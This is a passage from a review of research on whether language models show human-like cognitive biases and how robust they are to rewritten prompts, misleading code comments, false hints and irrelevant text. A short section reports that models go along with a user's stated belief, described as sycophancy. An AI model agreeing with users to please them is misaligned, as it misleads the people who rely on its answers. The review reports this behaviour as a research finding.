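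Giving the anchor function a different name made a negligible difference to the effect on Codex. But the effect depended on the anchor sharing at least one line with the end of the prompt, which is a narrow condition for a general bias.

A model's bias can resemble the human effect in behaviour or in the process behind it. A resemblance in process is hard to show, because psychologists haven't established the process in people. Tversky and Kahneman thought that their subjects started from the number on the wheel of fortune and adjusted. According to Thorstad, studies that tried to trace people's thinking found no sign of adjustment in such experiments for two decades, and later work found it only in a few cases, mostly where people supply their own starting point. Huang and colleagues, who built CogBias, claim only that the models' behaviour resembles human bias.

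Even the behaviour of models and people often differs. People who know something about a quantity still give the anchor some weight, so their anchoring index is typically about 0.49, according to Bose. gpt-oss-120b scored at one extreme or the other. Testing a model on quantities it partly knows would show whether it can also score in between, but Bose hasn't done this yet.

The same test result can also mean something different for a model than for a person. To measure optimism bias, Malberg and colleagues ask a model how likely a situation is to happen to an unspecified person, and then how likely it is to happen to the model itself. People who think they are less likely than others to fall ill are often too optimistic, but a language model that gives itself a lower chance of illness is correct, because it cannot fall ill.

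### Wrong, but not in the human way

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, marked every answer separately for correctness and human likeness. They gave seven models twelve tasks from the psychology of reasoning, ten times each. A wrong answer counted as human-like only if it matched the bias the task was designed to reveal. The table gives the number of answers of each kind, out of 120 per model, calculated from the published proportions.

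| Model | Correct | Wrong, human-like | Wrong, other | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97 | 5 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 78 | 15 | 26 | 1 |
| Bard | 71 | 10 | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40 | 26 | 53 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29 | 4 | 84 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26 | 20 | 73 | 1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 0 | 46 | 50 |

Only 80 of the 419 wrong answers (19%) were human-like. The rest included faulty arithmetic, illogical steps and sound reasoning followed by the wrong conclusion. Anyone who recorded only accuracy would have counted all 419 errors as evidence of human-like irrationality, since every task was a classic test of a human bias. The models could also answer the same prompt correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. These models are long out of date, so the proportions don't describe current ones, but the method still works for any model.

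The two kinds of error aren't always easy to tell apart. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning. Llama 2 7B wrote that keeping the first door would lose and switching would win, then concluded that switching made no difference. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi use this as an example of an answer that is neither correct nor human-like. The reasoning is strange, but plenty of people also conclude that switching makes no difference, so someone who looked only at final answers might count more of the errors as human-like.

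The study's results on easier versions of three tasks are harder to explain away. People do better on some of these tasks when the wording is clearer or the setting more familiar. Only one of the easier versions, about interpreting an AIDS test, helped the models (except the Llama 2 models) in the way it helps people. If a model's errors had the same source as human errors, we would expect the same changes to reduce them.

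A model may also produce a human-like result because it has read about the experiment. Bose gave gpt-oss-120b framing problems with and without a label saying they came from a framing study. Without the label, the share of answers choosing the certain option differed by 2 percentage points between the two wordings. With it, the difference was 62 points on the disease problem and 79 points on an invented logistics problem, compared with about 50 in people. The invented problem had no published result for the model to remember, but the model may have learned what is supposed to happen in a framing experiment. In the same study, the sunk-cost effect, people's tendency to continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, was essentially absent with or without the label.

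This complicates the case for framing effects, which had looked like the strongest example of a real bias. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a summary of an earlier version of his paper, Thorstad accepts Talboy and Fuller's evidence that language models show framing effects, and considers the effects undesirable. The second premise is easier to defend for framing than for anchoring, because the two wordings describe the same programmes and give no reason to switch. Bose's result casts more doubt on the third premise, because an effect that appears only when the prompt names the experiment would seldom affect an ordinary user. But Bose tested framing in one model, with one scenario of each kind, so other models may well behave differently.

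### Bias tests with an answer key

The CogBias definition, with its computable correct answers, brings the two measures close together. They still don't merge, as Jhang's test of base-rate neglect shows. Base-rate neglect is the failure to allow for how common something was to begin with. The prompts describe a test that detects 90% of real cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others, and ask how likely a case is to be real after a positive result. The correct answer follows from Bayes' rule:

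Probability = (0.9 × base rate) / (0.9 × base rate + 0.1 × (1 − base rate))

Jhang measured the average error and a slope, which describes how strongly the answers respond to the base rate when both are expressed as log-odds. A slope of 1 is correct, and a slope of 0 means the model ignores the base rate. The two models in this table are invented.

| Base rate | Correct answer (%) | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
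|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3 | 90.0 | 15.4 |
| 10% | 50.0 | 90.0 | 66.7 |
| 30% | 79.4 | 90.0 | 88.5 |
| Average error (points) | 0 | 44.1 | 10.9 |
| Slope | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Model A ignores the base rate and repeats the test's detection rate. Model B always gives double the correct odds, so every answer is wrong, but it responds correctly to changes in the base rate. Both would fail a test of accuracy, but only Model A has the bias. When Jhang asked the real models for a single answer, they had slopes near 1 and small errors, so they showed little sign of either problem.

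Some tests link the bias to one specific wrong answer. In a well-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. That answer is evidence of the bias, unlike other mistakes such as 20 cents. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave questions of this type to a decision model called Jev, which chose the correct option in all 500 responses to each of nine items. Jev gave the tempting wrong answers average probabilities of at most 9%.

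In *DERELAB* (2026), a model answers a question and then receives new information that changes the correct answer. Keeping the first answer counts as anchoring, so every anchored answer is wrong by definition. The anchoring rate is still more informative than accuracy, because a model could also go wrong by changing its answer when it shouldn't. GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of such cases on problems involving general rules with exceptions, but in only 5% on problems involving properties that one category inherits from another. That difference is hard to explain by a single, general anchoring bias.

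An answer key can also depend on a disputed norm. In the Wason selection task, four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and the rule to test is "if a card has an ace on one side, it has a two on the other". By strict logic, one should turn over the ace and the seven, since only they could reveal an exception. Most people don't, and many turn over the ace and the two. Thorstad describes an alternative theory in which people are trying to learn whether aces and twos tend to go together. If both are fairly rare, the ace and the two are the most informative cards. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi include this task and mark answers by the rules of logic, so some of the errors they count as human-like would be good choices under the alternative theory.

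### Bias cues in benchmark questions

Sun and Kok (2024), in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, instead started with questions that have known answers. They took two-option questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and FinQA, which is about companies' earnings reports. They added a sentence to the end of each question, expressing a user's confirmation bias (favouring information that fits what one already believes) or availability bias. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two open models all became less accurate.

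The study is about cognitive bias, but its main result is an accuracy drop. The bias belongs to the imagined user. When a model goes along with this user's belief, its behavior is closer to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. "Confirmation bias" would be the wrong name because the model isn't defending a belief of its own.

Having only two options also makes it hard to tell why accuracy fell. If the added sentence favours the wrong option, every new error agrees with the sentence, whether the model followed it or was confused by the extra text. A second set of prompts, with sentences that favour the right option, would help distinguish the two. Suppose accuracy is 70% without any added sentence and 55% when the sentence favours the wrong option. If the model is following the sentence, accuracy should rise when the sentence favours the right option, perhaps to 85%. If the model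 is confused, accuracy should stay near 55%. In the first case, accuracy averaged over both sets of prompts is 70%, so the average would show no drop even though the sentences strongly affect the model's answers.

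## Do more capable models stop failing when prompts are rewritten?

A more capable model might stop making an error, make it less often, or handle one rewrite but still fail on another. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that failures become rarer. But some disappear only when people use the model in a certain way, and some strong models handle almost every rewrite well but do badly on one.

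### Has anyone repeated the Codex experiments?

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Jones and Steinhardt's experiments on today's leading models. The closest test is Zhang and colleagues' test of unfinished functions, which uses HumanEval and two of the same framing lines, `pass` and `raise NotImplementedError`, but covers fairly small open models.

Among those models, being better at coding didn't prevent copying. Seed-Coder-8B solved 81.1% of HumanEval, compared with 32.9% for Codex, and never left a function unfinished on the original prompts. When the prompt included one unfinished function above the task, it left 98.2% of its own functions unfinished. Qwen3-14B's rate of unfinished functions rose from 5.5% to 97.6%.

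The three chat models that always finished the function when answering freely sometimes failed to when the researchers started each answer with the code from the prompt and had the model continue it. Two of the models left about a third of the functions unfinished, and the third, Qwen3-8B, left 4.3% unfinished. A chat format can therefore hide the tendency to copy without removing it.

Many code editors ask a model to fill a gap in a file, with code both above and below it. An unfinished function below the gap also raised the share of functions that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B left unfinished, from 1.2% to between 63% and 67%, depending on which unfinished function was used.

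The other Codex experiments have at most loose successors. In one, Shen and colleagues studied misleading names and found that neither special instructions nor further training removed the effect. The experiment on deleting files seems to have no successor.

### Misleading comments and renamed code

Programmers often disable code by turning it into a comment. For *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 Python files with a known defect, cut out the faulty lines and put them back nearby as a comment. The coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then had to fill the gap. They produced more defects with the commented-out defect than with no added comment or with random commented-out code, and the defect rate reached 58% in the worst case.

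The failure signature was the original defect, which a code-scanning program could recognise even if the assistant wrote it differently. The assistants still produced defects when the researchers deleted the second half of the commented-out code. This goes beyond the Codex anchoring result, which word-for-word repetition could largely explain. Telling the assistants to ignore the faulty comment reduced defects by at most 22%.

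In *CodeCrash* (2025), Lam, Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of rewrites, none of which changed the right answer. Models had to work out what a short program returns for a given input. Seventeen models answering without step-by-step reasoning lost an average of 4.6 percentage points of accuracy when neutral labels replaced the names in the program, 6.5 when the program contained irrelevant code, and 13.5 when comments misdescribed what it did. Larger models usually lost less than smaller ones from the same developer. The relationship between model size and cognitive bias is less clear.

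The researchers also tested three models trained to reason at length, running o3-mini at two levels of effort. The table gives results on 479 questions about programs written by people. The last four columns show accuracy drops in percentage points. A "false hint" is a comment that suggests a plausible but wrong result for the program.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Changed names and structure, plus irrelevant code | Misleading comments | Misleading print statements | False hints |
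|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 64.5 | 18.3 | 18.8 | 15.7 | 17.2 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0 | 0.6 | 12.3 | 3.6 | 19.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 28.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The reasoning models had almost no trouble with changes to the code itself, but false hints still misled o3-mini. More reasoning made it do worse on these hints, even though the same extra reasoning halved the damage from misleading comments. Reasoning doesn't always have this effect, since GPT-4o lost nothing to false hints when it worked step by step, scoring 94.8% with them and 94.4% without. The o3-mini result is the clearest case of a weakness that disappears for some kinds of rewrite but remains for others. Golsefid's results show a similar pattern, with models that coped well with typos and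 layout failing on impossible premises.

False hints can also make a model's reasoning longer, which accuracy doesn't measure. DeepSeek-R1 almost never followed the false hints, but its reasoning became almost three times as long. On four of the 479 questions, QwQ-32B wrote more than 32,000 tokens. In the case the researchers examined most closely, it reached the right answer early, began reconsidering it because of the hint, and ended by writing "Hmm" thousands of times.

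A newer model can also look more fragile than an older one. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) used the same kind of task and found that GPT-5.2 fell from 99.2% to 76.4% when they restructured the programs, and to 75.8% when they renamed the variables. Gemini 3 Pro started at the same level and fell only to 95.8% and 98.4%. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and earlier OpenAI model, scored 87.9% and 93.9% after the same changes.

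GPT-5.2 may have scored so well on the original questions because it had memorised the benchmark. When the researchers left the programs alone but added instructions about data types and errors, its accuracy on those questions fell from 99.1% to 76.2%. It then scored 76.0% on the same programs with new inputs. It scored 99% only when the programs, inputs and instructions were all in their published form. Spiess and colleagues instead guess that GPT-5 Nano is a compressed model and that compression made it more robust. They also ran the commercial models on their default settings, which may have given the models different amounts of reasoning.

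Some studies describe how the output changes as well as how often it is wrong:

- *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code. A search for the planted names would find this failure.
- In *When Names Disappear* (2025), removing the informative names from a program turned a model's summary of its purpose into a line-by-line account.
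- *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested anchoring cues in prompts that asked eight models to find security flaws. Six shifted in the expected direction, the GPT model shifted the other way, and Mistral's direction depended on the type of anchor. A signature that works for one model may therefore fail for another.

### Irrelevant text and longer reasoning

Results on irrelevant text are more mixed. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models questions from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring. Without the red herring, models that reason by default scored about 67%, and those with no reasoning mode scored 44%. Adding it lowered both groups' scores by between 11 and 14 points, and the paper concludes that reasoning gives no protection. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a loss of 14 points from 67% is proportionally smaller than a loss of 11 from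 44%. But the number of added wrong answers is similar in both groups.

Reasoning seems to help more in *DAGGER* (2026), which added distracting details to maths problems. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points, while models prompted with worked examples lost up to 41. However, the reasoning models used about five times as many tokens.

The amount of irrelevant text matters too. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), the share of problems on which Grok-3-Beta got the steps right fell from 43% with one irrelevant item to 19% with fifteen. An accuracy drop from "irrelevant text" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers report how much they added. All three tests are older than the leading models of late 2026.

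Longer reasoning can give irrelevant text in a prompt more chances to cause errors. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking attended much more to the irrelevant words when its answer was wrong than when it was right. This doesn't prove that the attention caused the errors, since harder problems could cause both.

Distractions in images affect a model's reasoning differently from distractions in text. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that adding distracting sentences made a model's reasoning longer, and 89% of the extra words were in sentences that mentioned a distraction. Distracting objects in a picture lowered accuracy without making the reasoning longer. The paper suggests that the model takes in a picture once, as a fixed set of tokens, and then reasons from those tokens. If so, more reasoning can't correct an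 initial misreading.

### Humanity's First Exam

Most of these studies compare averages, and an average can rise while many individual answers get worse. In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of code for designing computer chips, renaming raised one model's accuracy by 9.8 points but made 19.5% of its previously correct answers wrong.

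Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this kind of inconsistency in current models. It has 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original, called the seed, and three variants that test the same skill with different names, wording or pictures.

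To check that the questions were easy, the researchers gave each seed to four people, who could use only pen and paper or a plain notepad. They kept a family if at least three of the four answered its seed correctly, which left 251 of 315 families. An audit for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys removed another 115. People answered the remaining seeds correctly 90.8% of the time.

The researchers then ran 18 models six times on every question, without tools. Their main measure is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. They estimate it from the six runs. If a model got a question right *c* times out of six, the chance that four runs picked at random from the six are all correct is

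C(c,4) / C(6,4)

where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. This gives 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. Multiplying the figures for the four questions gives the family's score, so one wrong answer in 24 runs cuts it from 1 to 1/3. The table shows the averages for eight of the models at their highest tested level of reasoning.

| Model | Single run correct (%) | Four runs of a question all correct (%) | All 16 runs of a family correct (%) |
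|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single runs but averaged 85.8% on the 16-run measure. Some drop is inevitable when a model has to succeed 16 times. If each run had an independent 97% chance of success, all 16 would succeed only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The models did much better than that because their failures cluster on particular questions. Repeated failures on the same question count against only one family, so they lower the score less than the same number of failures spread over many questions.

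Failures cluster mostly on single questions and hardly at all within families. For Gemini 4 Carbon, if all 16 runs were independent, the figure would be 0.956¹⁶, or about 49%. Allowing for repeated failures on the same question, but treating the four questions in a family as independent, gives 0.938⁴, or about 77%. The actual figure is only slightly higher, at 80.5%. So knowing that a model fails one question helps little in predicting whether it will fail the other three. A model that lacked the skill altogether would tend to fail all four.

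Different models often fail on the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. It produced 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three questions in the family produced 11 in total.

#### What extra reasoning changes

Extra reasoning helped much more with text than with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its 16-run score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Across all 18 models, extra reasoning raised the score for counting objects by an average of 1.9 points. This fits the suggestion that models reason from a single reading of a picture.

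For GPT-6.2 Astra, extra reasoning mainly removed occasional errors. At both low and high reasoning effort, it had a 97.9% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four tries, but its chance of being right all four times rose from 90.7% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort. The failures that remained at high effort were mostly on about 2% of the questions, which the model got wrong nearly every time, so asking again would rarely fix them.

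#### What the scores say about ordinary use

The researchers kept a seed only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and they chose the variants in a similar way with seven models. Because the questions were selected for known failures, the scores don't show how often a model fails on easy questions in general. That rate is probably lower.

This selection also makes progress look faster than it was, because the models used to choose the questions were bound to do badly on them. It is fairer to compare models that weren't used to choose the questions. In OpenAI's Sol series, the 16-run score rose from 54.2% for GPT-5.6 to 79.1% for GPT-6.1 and 86.9% for GPT-6.2. This is good evidence that such failures are becoming rarer, although GPT-5.6 Sol may share some weaknesses with GPT-5.5, which was used to choose them.

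The 16-run scores have no human equivalent because people answered each seed once and never saw the variants. On single tries, the best models were more accurate than people, who scored 90.8%. That score is somewhat inflated because the researchers had dropped the seeds that people found hard.

#### Inconsistency without a described failure

*Humanity's First Exam* shows that a model is inconsistent more clearly than it shows what goes wrong, because its variants don't change one thing at a time. In one family, the seed asks for the color of the second letter of every word in a picture, and a variant with a different picture asks for the colors of all the vowels. If a model fails only the variant, the cause could be the new instruction, the new picture or both.

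Kelly and colleagues later used Claude Fable 5.2 to classify the errors by cause, taking one wrong answer for each question a model had failed. It attributed 73% of these answers to misreading an image. A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. But "misreading an image" is too broad a category to predict which images a model will get wrong.

A smaller group, 8% of the wrong answers, is closer to a failure mode. In these, the model either accepted a false premise or gave the standard solution to a familiar puzzle even though a key detail had been changed. The second error has an obvious failure signature, which is the answer to the original puzzle. A researcher could test for it by changing one detail in each of several puzzles that a model solves and counting how often the model still gives the original answer.
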